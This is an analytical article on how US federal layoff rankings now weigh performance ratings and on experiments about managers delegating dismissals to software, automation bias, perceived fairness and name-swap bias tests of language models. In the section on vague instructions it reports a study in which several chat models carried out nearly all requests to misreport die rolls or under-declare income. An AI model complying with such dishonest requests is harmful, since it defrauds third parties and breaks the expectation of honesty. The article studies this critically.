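Performance ratings now come first in deciding which employees agencies keep. Under the rules described in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*, a memo from OPM's director (Kupor, 2026), each of an employee's last three ratings earns 7 points at Level 5, 5 at Level 4, 3 at Level 3 and nothing below that. Veterans with a serious service-connected disability get 5 extra points, and others with veterans' preference get 3. Agencies break ties by tenure subgroup, then by actual start date. Subgroup I is mostly career employees, and subgroup II is mostly people still working towards that status.

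The memo includes this sample register:

| Rank | Employee | Ratings | Rating points | Veterans' points | Total | Tenure subgroup | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rivera | 5, 5, 4 | 19 | 0 | 19 | I | April 2018 |
| 2 | Singh | 5, 4, 3 | 15 | 3 | 18 | I | August 2013 |
| 3 | Morgan | 5, 4, 3 | 15 | 3 | 18 | I | January 2020 |
| 4 | Taylor | 4, 4, 3 | 13 | 5 | 18 | II | July 2023 |
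| 5 | Nguyen | 4, 4, 4 | 15 | 3 | 18 | II | November 2023 |
| 6 | Owens | 5, 5, 3 | 17 | 0 | 17 | I | May 2016 |

If the agency must lay off one person, it lays off Owens. But if a clerk enters one of Rivera's 5s as a 4 by mistake, Rivera's total drops from 19 to 17, level with Owens. Owens wins the tie because of an earlier start date, so Rivera falls from first place to last and loses the job instead.

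Under the old rules, the same error would have cut Rivera's extra service from 19 years to 18. Rivera would have ranked fourth of the six either way, and the agency would have laid off Nguyen. The new formula is easier to follow and probably reflects job performance better, but its totals are so close together that a small error can change who is laid off.

OPM defends the change by arguing that recent performance should count for more than time served. Kupor wrote that the new system gives "real weight" to ratings and will work only if they are honest, according to FedManager's *OPM Releases New Guidance*. The Partnership for Public Service's *comments on Office of Personnel Management Reduction in Force proposed rule* (2026) make nearly the same point as an objection, arguing that the government should fix its rating system before it relies on the ratings. Another comment opposing the change,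 published by the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that Congress required objective procedures to protect employees from favouritism.

A separate rule makes accurate ratings harder to guarantee. Agencies may now limit the share of employees who receive the top two ratings, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*. A manager who has six outstanding employees but can rate only five that highly must mark one down. If that person gets a 4 instead of a 5, they lose two points, as Rivera did through the clerk's error. But the database correctly records the manager's rating, so there is no error to report.

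Anyone who receives a layoff notice may inspect the full register, including colleagues' names and relevant data, and the agency must correct any mistake it discovers and adjust the layoff to match. If the agency refuses, most employees without a union grievance procedure must now appeal to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) instead of the Merit Systems Protection Board. In *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026), OPM says it expects this to be faster and cheaper. However, OPM wrote the formula and is a defendant in the HHS case because of its alleged part in those cuts. This would count as a conflict of interest under the VerA checklist.

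An agency also doesn't have to rank employees in a retention register if it plans to abolish every position in a competitive area within 180 days. Employees can then inspect the list of people in the area, so someone in Adams's position could at least see that the agency had put her in the wrong office.

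## Experiments on managers who can delegate a dismissal

After HHS sent out faulty layoff notices, its spokesman blamed the department's records. Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for arranging a decision so that people blame someone or something else for its unpopular results. A manager could do this by letting software choose whom to dismiss.

People do use other people this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could appoint an agent to decide how much money to give away, and tended to choose agents who gave the least. The evidence that people use machines for the same purpose is weak. There is better evidence that people ask machines to do things they wouldn't do themselves, and that they often fail to correct a machine's mistakes.

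### Promoting or dismissing software engineers

The experiment closest to a layoff is in *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022), which asked 288 people in Germany, mostly graduate students and young professionals, to imagine running a big company's IT department. They had to predict from eight criteria how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants, either themselves or by letting an algorithm do it. Some learned that the company would promote engineers who scored above a threshold, and others that it would dismiss those who scored below one.

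Maasland and Weißmüller also varied whether people saw the algorithm at work first. Just under half completed ten practice rounds that showed its predictions next to the engineers' true scores. Together, the two comparisons produced four groups.

| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate dismissals more often than promotions | 4.4 percentage points more often | No, the difference could easily be chance |
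| People who have seen the algorithm perform delegate less | 15.1 points less often | Yes |
| Seeing it perform reduces delegation more for dismissals than for promotions | No significant difference between the two | No |

Only 66 people, or 23 percent, used the algorithm, although it was as accurate as they were. The people and the algorithm each missed the true score by about 20 points out of 100 on average. The share who delegated ranged from 10 percent among those who were promoting people and had seen the algorithm make mistakes to 32 percent among those who were dismissing people and hadn't seen it make mistakes.

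The experiment was too small to settle whether people prefer to delegate dismissals. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about 5 percentage points fewer people delegating to 14 points more. The paper's results also conflict, since its regression reports 41 percent lower odds of delegating for dismissals, while the raw shares were higher. Neither result is statistically significant, and a reversed label in the analysis might explain the conflict.

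One later comparison fits the blame avoidance theory better. Among people who trusted the algorithm more than human judgement and hadn't seen it perform, 68 percent delegated dismissals and 48 percent delegated promotions. But these subgroups were small, and the researchers asked about trust only after people had decided, so some may have adjusted their answers to match their choice.

The main weakness is that nobody could blame the participants for anything, and a larger sample would not fix this. The engineers were fictional, and accurate predictions improved a participant's chance of winning a gift voucher. This gave participants a reason to choose the better forecaster but little reason to use it to avoid blame. The journal later published an *Erratum* (2023), which adds a missing sentence about funding and changes none of the results.

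### Whether delegating to a machine reduces the blame

In the experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), someone could punish the participants. The 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For 76 of them, the agent was another participant. For the other 73, it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. A computer then picked one puzzle at random, and a third person received extra money only if the answer was correct. The decider's own pay didn't depend on the answer.

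The third person could respond by adding up to €4 to the decider's pay or taking up to €4 away. They had to name an amount for each possible case before finding out which had occurred. These were the average amounts, in euro cents, when the answer was wrong:

| Available agent | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 72.9 | 82.6 | 9.7 |
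| Algorithm | 85.3 | 129.6 | 44.3 |

The average decider received a bonus even after a bad outcome, so "punishment" mostly means a smaller bonus. Deciders who delegated to a person gained almost nothing, while those who delegated to the algorithm gained 44 cents, a difference that chance would produce about 4 percent of the time. When the answer was right, delegating to either one made no significant difference.

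Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people escape punishment, but they did not test the difference between the 44-cent gain and the 10-cent gain. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in five. The result is therefore weak evidence that blaming a machine works better than blaming a colleague, and the experiment needs repeating with more people.

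Participants also didn't seem to expect any such advantage. Fifty-six percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to the other person, a difference that could again be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had got many puzzles wrong, which is a good reason to let someone else's answers count.

Other research conflicts on who gets the blame. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that workers more readily blame AI "employees" for mistakes and become sloppier. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that an employee paired with AI may instead bear the main responsibility, much like the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. Both could be true in the same layoff, since a director who hands the selection to a tool resembles Feier's deciders, while the line manager who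 signs the tool's list looks more like the employee paired with AI.

### How vague instructions affect what people ask for

A manager may also like software because it accepts vague instructions when explicit ones would be embarrassing to give. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

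In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine through one of three interfaces.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
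| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were more likely to ask for cheating the less precisely they had to describe it. The last figure partly reflects how Köbis and colleagues counted, because only one of the dial's seven settings qualified as honest, and someone choosing at random would have missed it six times in seven. But their main findings held when they compared the sizes of the reported numbers instead, so the counting method can't explain the whole pattern.

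A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate through the vaguer interfaces, which make it easier to deny having asked for anything dishonest. About half delegated whichever interface they had, although the interface did matter once they had decided to delegate. As in the two German experiments, people showed little sign of choosing the machine as an excuse.

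When 390 people typed their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, close to the share who cheated by writing rules. In the die task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked machines to declare slightly less of the income than they asked people to declare, 83 percent compared with 85 percent.

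The human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents followed only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98 percent of these requests and Llama 3.3 followed 79 percent. In the tax task, the models followed about 60 percent. An explicit ban at the end of each request reduced compliance most. A general reminder about honesty was less reliable: in the die task, cheating remained the most common response of the three newer models, but in the tax task, a reminder at the end of the request made every model except Llama mostly honest. All four models are now old, so these rates are poor evidence of what current models would do.

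Misreporting a die roll differs from choosing whom to lay off because it is unmistakably a lie, the most anyone can gain is 25 cents, and no one loses a job. Most layoffs are lawful, and there is seldom one correct list that a manager could falsify.

The finding about interfaces probably carries over better than the rates of cheating. Suppose a manager wants to dismiss employees who take a lot of medical leave. With a fixed-rule tool, the manager would have to write a rule that penalises medical leave, which many would hesitate to do. With a statistical tool, the manager could use training data from past layoffs that fell on such employees, or set the goal of keeping whoever has the highest total output. That goal penalises leave, as it did for Anna, without the manager having to mention it.

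Most of the managers in Resume Builder's survey who used AI relied on a chatbot, and chatbots fall somewhere between these cases. A manager can type a vague goal into one, but in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who typed instructions were about as honest as those who wrote rules. The effect of delegation also depends on the task. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where players must contribute jointly to prevent a shared loss.

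### How often reviewers follow bad advice

A manager who isn't trying to avoid blame may still approve a bad layoff list because of automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks a problem, such as a missing performance review, because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a recommendation that the evidence doesn't support.

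Recent experiments on this have studied hiring, where researchers can control exactly how bad the advice is. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people hiring recommendations from a simulated AI to see whether they would correct the many that were racially biased.

In the study described by University of Washington (2025), each participant saw a job description and five candidates. Two were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose.

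Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice was severely biased, they chose the candidates it preferred about 90 percent of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Wilson and colleagues add that the advice could sway even people who considered it poor or unimportant. The bias was also hard to see in a single decision, because picking one qualified candidate over another is not an obvious mistake. The pattern appears only across many choices, as it does when every department in a company cuts slightly more women than men.

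By contrast, professionals in a larger European experiment "largely ignored AI advice", according to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024). Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany, and gave them either fair or discriminatory AI advice on hiring or lending. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their independence did not prevent discrimination.

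The two studies disagree about how often people follow AI, but in neither did reviewers reliably tell good advice from bad. An employer therefore can't judge its review process by how often managers overrule the tool. Suppose a layoff list has 40 names, four of them mistakes, and managers strike out 10 percent of the names more or less at random. On average they will remove 0.4 mistaken names and 3.6 correct ones, even though a 10 percent override rate would look healthy in a report to the board.

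Experience doesn't reliably prevent people from relying too much on AI. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI could still default to its advice when its recommendations were inconsistent. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes another study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when using a better AI. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". The finding supports the worry that people will scrutinise better tools less, even if the remaining mistakes are just as serious for the people affected.

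Layoffs may be easier to review than job applications because a line manager often knows the employees, as Marta's did. But this advantage disappears when someone more senior reviews the list.

### Warnings, accountability and explanations

Employers often respond to automation bias by reminding reviewers that the decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested such a reminder on 93 people, mostly psychology students. In each of two tasks, participants used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten job applicants. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these planted errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

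One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check the dashboard's ratings. A third group read that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

People who received the reminder about responsibility said they felt more responsible, but they neither checked significantly more nor chose better applicants than the first group. The warning about errors did increase checking. In the first task, people who read it opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. They didn't choose significantly better applicants either, but they rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

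Checking may still help. Across the whole sample, people who looked at more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so the task was fairly easy and left little room for improvement. With only about 30 people in each group, Kupfer and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit.

Their test of accountability was also mild. The participants expected some questions about their reasons, but nobody's job or reputation depended on the answers, and the researchers never actually asked them to justify anything. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias. They also cite research suggesting that people perform better when they must answer for how they decide than for the result alone.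 For layoffs, that would favour asking managers which records they checked for each name over asking them to sign a statement accepting responsibility.

There is less evidence about explanations. Kupfer and colleagues gave some people a single matching score for each applicant, and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The extra detail made no significant difference to accuracy, but separate ratings don't explain how the software reached them. The EU's data protection supervisor questions the assumption that explainable AI improves human oversight (EDPS, 2025). An explanation might have helped Marta's manager if it had shown that her score was based on closed claims, but much less if it had only given a plausible reason for selecting a name he didn't recognise.

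### What the experiments leave out about real layoffs

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked managers to choose whom to lay off with AI advice. Two recent papers on managers come fairly close, and both found reluctance to use AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. A video about AI displacing workers reduced managers' willingness to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The average manager who saw it was less willing than roughly two-thirds of those who saw an unrelated video. Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found in four studies that leaders were reluctant to let AI handle conversations with employees, mainly because people expect leaders to show that they care.

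Neither study measured the choice of whom to dismiss. A manager could insist on breaking the news in person and still let a chatbot make that choice. The managers in the first study were also only stating their intentions, which had no consequences for them and might change if a finance department gave them a target and a deadline.

An executive who may have to testify about a layoff has more reason to blame the software than a student playing an IT chief in an experiment, but also more reason to check the list. Online experiments can't show which motive is stronger in practice. They also last less than an hour, while automation bias tends to grow when a system has worked for a long time without visible errors. An HR department that has used the same tool for three years may check its recommendations far less carefully than a new user would.

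Executives also have choices that most experiments remove, such as picking the vendor, changing the criteria after seeing a draft, and deciding who else will sign. Köbis and colleagues tested a similar choice in a supplementary study, where participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An executive who compares draft lists from several tools and keeps the tool that produced the most convenient one would be making much the same choice, without giving the tool an improper instruction.

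## Experiments on how workers and the public react

Experiments conflict on whether employees resent layoffs less when software chooses the names, as a manager may expect. In some, people consider a personnel decision less fair when an algorithm makes it. In others, people who receive bad news consider it fairer from AI than from a manager.

### Experiments in which algorithms seemed less fair

An early study, *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018), suggested that reactions depend on the task. In 2016, 228 US residents each read about one of four workplace decisions, made by either a manager or an algorithm. Two of the decisions seemed to need mostly mechanical skill and the other two human judgement. Participants rated how fair the decision was to the worker or applicant, from 1 to 7.

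| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Calling in coffee shop staff | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Evaluating a call centre worker | 6.1 | 3.4 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in the first two rows, but not those in the last two. Participants doubted that the algorithm could judge a tone of voice or see past the keywords in a résumé. Lee had instead expected it to seem fairer at hiring and evaluation, where a manager has more room for favouritism. Choosing whom to lay off is closer to evaluating the call centre worker than to assigning maintenance. But only about 28 people saw each version, and nobody in the stories lost a job.

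At least one experiment has described a mass layoff. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) told 199 people that a company was either laying off or promoting half its workforce. Depending on the version, either an algorithm or division managers had chosen the employees. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the fairness of the algorithm's choices 4.2 on average and the managers' 4.9, a difference of half a standard deviation. The gap did not differ significantly between layoffs and promotions. Participants thought the algorithm had considered more factors than the managers had, but had paid less attention to leadership, attitude and potential.

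The same researchers then emailed a survey to the staff of a large private university, who already knew that changes to HR practices were coming. The 1,654 people who completed it read about a process that other universities were considering for promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. Either an "HR algorithm" or an "HR team" would decide, using either numbers such as hours worked or qualities such as leadership. Fairness ratings averaged 3.35 for the algorithm and 3.52 for the team, a gap of only 0.11 standard deviations. Using numbers instead of qualities lowered the ratings slightly more, by 0.18 standard deviations, so employees seem to have minded what the process measured at least as much as who ran it.

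This experiment is the more realistic of the two because participants judged something that could plausibly happen to them. But only about one in six of the employees contacted took part, and none of the participants had received bad news.

In another of the experiments, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed either an algorithm or a person would score. When they learned little about the scoring, they rated both about equally fair. Describing what the evaluator would look for made the human seem fairer, but not the algorithm.

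### Experiments in which bad news seemed fairer from AI

In a 2026 summary for managers, Chao (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) and Choi (University of Cambridge) report nearly the opposite, that people are more likely to accept a negative decision as fair when AI made it. The summary is based on *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024), which describes six experiments with 2,794 participants. None of the experiments involved a layoff.

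In one experiment, 177 students in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project and a job offer. Either an HR manager or an AI system settled the dispute. Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, while those who won rated the two about the same. In a second experiment, 421 Americans imagined a similar dispute over a bonus, and those who lost rated the AI 0.53 points fairer.

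The scenario closest to a layoff in these experiments was a dismissal for misconduct. Participants imagined that they had caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. A manager or an AI then let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them immediately. Choi and Chao ran this version twice, with 248 Americans and with 638 people from other countries. Both times, participants who were dismissed considered the AI fairer than the manager, and those who considered the decision-maker fairer were more willing to accept the decision. Among those who were suspended, the AI had no significant advantage in either sample, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people generally prefer to hear bad news from a machine.

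Another experiment measured behaviour as well as opinions. Students clicked on dots as they appeared on a screen, and then either an AI or a research assistant told them all that they needed five more rounds of practice. The students who heard this from the AI considered it fairer, and students who gave higher fairness ratings tended to score better in the final round. Students also saw the AI as less emotional, which Choi and Chao think is why it seemed fairer.

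The last experiment tested whether the effect persists when people are warned that AI can learn to copy the biases of human managers. In it, 1,092 people imagined being refused a bonus, and some of them read this warning. Choi and Chao report that the warned group no longer rated the AI significantly fairer than the manager, but their test compares that group with the average of all three groups, not with the manager group. Their published figures imply that the AI's lead over the manager was about 0.29 points without the warning and 0.16 with it. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in five. The warning may have reduced the AI's advantage, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did, and Choi and Chao acknowledge that some of the advantage may remain.

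### Why the results conflict

The effects point in opposite directions, and the largest on each side are about the same size.

| Decision | Participant's position | AI's fairness rating minus the human's |
|---|---|---|
| Half a workforce laid off or promoted (Newman and colleagues) | Observer | −0.71 |
| University process for layoffs, promotions and pay (Newman and colleagues) | Employee, before any decision | −0.17 |
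| Dispute over a job offer (Choi and Chao) | Loser | +0.72 |
| Dispute over a bonus (Choi and Chao) | Loser | +0.53 |

The findings probably conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Newman and colleagues asked whether the process and its outcome were fair, while Choi and Chao asked whether the decision-maker was fair, impartial and free of bias. The last two qualities concern bias, where a machine has an obvious advantage over a manager who may have a favourite. An employee could believe that software has no favourites and still think it a bad way to choose whom to lay off.

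The participants' positions also differed. People who read about the mass layoff judged what had happened to strangers, while the people in the disputes imagined that they had lost. Choi and Chao argue that people who receive bad news look more closely at who decided, and find less to object to in a machine. The university employees were in between, and their ratings differed least. This explanation fits the table well, but testing it properly would require describing the same layoff to both observers and the people dismissed.

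Other research supports this only in part. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, a set of eleven studies of consumers, people reacted less positively to good news from an algorithm than from a human. The gap was smaller for bad news but did not reverse. Choi and Chao suggest that people who apply for something new react differently from employees who may lose what they have. If so, a layoff would be closer to the situations in their own studies, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

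The severity of the outcome explains much less. People lost their jobs in both the mass layoff and the speeding case, but the results were opposite.

Suspicion about motives is a more promising explanation. A manager settling a quarrel may dislike one of the people in it, but readers had little reason to suspect that division managers held grudges against half a workforce. Choi and Chao cite research in which people who expected discrimination preferred an algorithm until they learned that it had been trained on human judgements. An insurance claims handler who had fallen out with her manager might therefore welcome a selection tool, while Marta, whose manager rated her among the best in the firm, would have more reason to want him to choose.

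Newman and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people expect an algorithm to reduce them to numbers and ignore their circumstances. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, likewise attribute reactions across many studies to how capable people think AI is and how much they want to be treated as individuals. This may well explain why employees dislike being ranked by hours worked, but it doesn't explain why the experiments conflict. In one of Newman and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the algorithm less fair even though employees could put their results in context in a video. In the bonus experiment with the warning, people rated the AI fairer than the manager even though the AI had only the case and the company's policies to go on.

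Growing familiarity with AI can't be the whole explanation either. *Fairness Vs. Sociability* (Choi and Chao, 2021) reported in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that people responded more positively to bad news from AI. Familiarity could still have changed some reactions. Lee's participants doubted that a computer could interpret a conversation with a customer, and people who use chatbots every day may no longer doubt it. Repeating that experiment now would show how much of the objection was about the computer's ability.

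In a real layoff, the employees who keep their jobs are observers, so the mass layoff experiment is a better guide to their reactions, while those who lose their jobs are more like the losers in the disputes. If a company announces that an algorithm chose whom to dismiss, it might therefore meet less resistance from the people it dismisses but lose the trust of those it keeps.

### When software only advises

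Most of these experiments compare an algorithm that decides alone with a human who decides alone, but layoff tools usually advise a human. Choi and Chao didn't test joint decisions. Newman and colleagues tested them in an experiment on annual bonuses with 189 people. In one version, the algorithm set the bonuses and the HR team could adjust them by up to 10 percent. In another, the HR team set the bonuses and could consult an algorithm.

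People rated the two versions led by the algorithm less fair than the two led by humans, by about half a standard deviation. The researchers conclude that letting people adjust an algorithm's result slightly does little to make the algorithm seem fair. They didn't report a direct comparison between the adjustable version and the algorithm alone, and each group had fewer than 50 people. Still, the result gives employers a reason to doubt that a manager's signature will reassure people. The retail manager who received a list with 12 names already ticked was in much the same position as the HR team, whose power to adjust the result was limited to 10 percent.

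*When the Automated fire Backfires* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on how consumers judge companies that use algorithms for personnel decisions. Consumers considered these companies less ethical because treating employees as data seemed disrespectful. The effect was weaker when the algorithm assisted a human instead of replacing one, when the company said it had adopted the algorithm for its employees' benefit, and among consumers who readily accept inequalities of power.

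A company could exploit these findings by describing its process as led by humans when managers only approve a list. The experiments measure how fair a process looks from its description, and participants could not check whether the description was true.

### Whom people blame

People still blame humans when an AI system makes a harmful decision. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 people in three studies how much they blamed an AI system, its developers and its users for such a decision. In a layoff, the user would be the employer. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily. Blame for developers depended mostly on how unfair the decision seemed, while blame for users depended more on how much harm it did.

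Participants who thought it made sense to blame a machine blamed the AI as much as they blamed the people, while others chose not to blame it at all. When the AI gave a plainly discriminatory reason, such as race or gender, participants blamed its developers and users more, but they did not blame the AI more. Otherwise, simple explanations of the AI's decisions did not affect blame. An employer that adds such explanations to a selection tool therefore has little reason to expect them to change who gets blamed.

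These studies show how people divide blame when AI is involved, but not whether they would have blamed the employer more if a manager had made the same choice. Choi and Chao report a closer comparison by Bigman and colleagues (2023), who found that discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a human. Lima and colleagues also raise the concern that AI could become a "responsibility shield" by absorbing blame that belongs to people.

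Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, had participants read that either an algorithm or a human had wrongly rejected a man named John for a job or a mortgage. Among the 709 people in the main analysis, those who read about the algorithm had stronger negative feelings, found the error less acceptable and were less forgiving, but they also assigned less blame and accountability. This pattern held regardless of how severe the consequences were for John. Renier and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people held organisations less accountable for a failure described as technological than for one described as human.

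An employer that uses an algorithm probably escapes some, but far from all, of the blame for a particular mistake. People also blame the developers, and those who think machines can deserve blame assign some to the machine. But the employer can lose goodwill just for using the algorithm. Yan and colleagues found that consumers objected to the practice regardless of how accurate the algorithm's decisions were.

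### Whether fewer people would challenge a mistake

Chao and Choi write in their 2026 summary that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision by AI. But in their experiments, participants rated how acceptable the decision was and how committed they felt to the company. They were not offered an appeal or asked whether they would make one. Acceptance and appeals are probably related, but an employee who has lost a bonus may stay quiet to protect their job, a reason that someone who has been laid off no longer has.

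The study about John is some evidence against the idea that weaker blame makes people passive. Participants were more inclined to act when the algorithm had made the mistake. But their options were to improve the algorithm, stop using it, or keep using or abandon the company behind it. Improving the algorithm could help later applicants but would not get John the job or the mortgage.

The lawsuits against Xsolla, Meta and the US health department show that some people challenge layoffs in which they believe software or bad data played a part, but not how many others accepted a mistake. In the experiments, researchers also tell every participant who made the decision. Real employees often don't know, and those who never learn that software was involved can't be calmed or angered by it.

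If the effect on appeals is real, it could also hide the tool's errors from the employer. Suppose managers wrongly select 20 people for layoff in one division and a tool wrongly selects 20 in another. Half of the managers' 20 appeal successfully, but only a quarter of the tool's 20 do, because more of them assume the computer was impartial. The employer learns of ten mistakes by the managers and five by the tool, and may conclude the tool makes half as many mistakes.

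Chao and Choi sensibly recommend that employers offer human review and formal appeals, and that they track complaints to find problems with an AI system. But given their findings, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the system works well. Employers would also need to check a random sample of unappealed layoff selections, preferably by asking the line managers who know the employees' work.

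## Tests of what language models recommend about employees

An employer can test a language model for bad advice before any employee appeals, by giving it the same employee's file twice with one detail changed, such as the name, and comparing the answers. Researchers have run many tests like this on hiring but very few on layoffs. The tests suggest that newer models are fairly consistent and less biased by race and sex than the models of 2023, but they don't show whether a model can correctly identify which employees a firm should keep.

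### How a name-swap test works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models with a method from field experiments in which economists sent employers fictitious résumés under different names. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. Both applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model had to act as an HR manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

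In a test on pairs of applicants, one White-named and one Black-named, GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1 percent of all pairs, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap economists measured in a field experiment on 108 large US companies. Only pairs with different answers can show a bias, and a manager who tried 30 pairs would see perhaps two of them, too few to tell bias from chance.

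### Bias by race, sex and age

The racial gap has since reversed and then shrunk. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names, but most favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference in that direction is also unequal treatment.

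In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the requests were about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, their data rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four people.

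Earlier results are a poor guide to current models. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) found a strong preference for White and female names, and *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) found small but significant differences between groups in how often models wrote acceptance emails. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) also covers old models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, because it is based on a 2024 master's thesis. Overall, those models hired women 14 percent more often than men with identical résumés. Most of them still recommended lower pay for women, so a model can evidently pass a test on one personnel question and fail on another.

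Age is the main exception to the improvement. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared two versions of ten fairly small models that anyone can download. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the post-trained version was trained further to follow instructions. Each model chose between two applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year. Post-training made the models rely more on skills and experience, but it also made eight of the ten less favorable to applicants over 45. On average, it lowered these applicants' callback rate by 3.6 percentage points relative to applicants under 35.

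Post-training also made the models' recommendations more alike. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, and it was higher for older applicants (20.1 percent) than for younger ones (14.5 percent). Someone laid off on one model's advice may then apply to employers whose models make similar recommendations.

Some evidence also suggests that greater capability can make bias worse. Tech Brew describes research in which newer models, after being given only a few past outcomes, sorted invented ethnic groups into different jobs more sharply than older models did. Name-swap tests usually start each request afresh, so they would miss a bias that a model picks up from an employer's previous decisions.

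### What models say about workers in general

In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they agreed with general statements about work. Each statement was paired with one making the opposite claim, such as that male managers tend to be more effective than female managers, and the reverse. The researchers put each statement to each model 30 times in each of 12 languages, which produced 43,200 answers. They scored the answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, then combined each pair of statements into one score.

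| Topic | Direction of the average score | Models that leaned this way |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female managers | Female | 10 of 10 |
| Candidates with an employment gap | They perform as well as others | 10 of 10 |
| Hiring younger or older workers | Older | 9 of 10 |
| Remote or office work | Remote | 10 of 10 |
| Four-day or five-day week | Four-day | 10 of 10 |
| AI-assisted or human-only hiring | AI-assisted | 10 of 10 |

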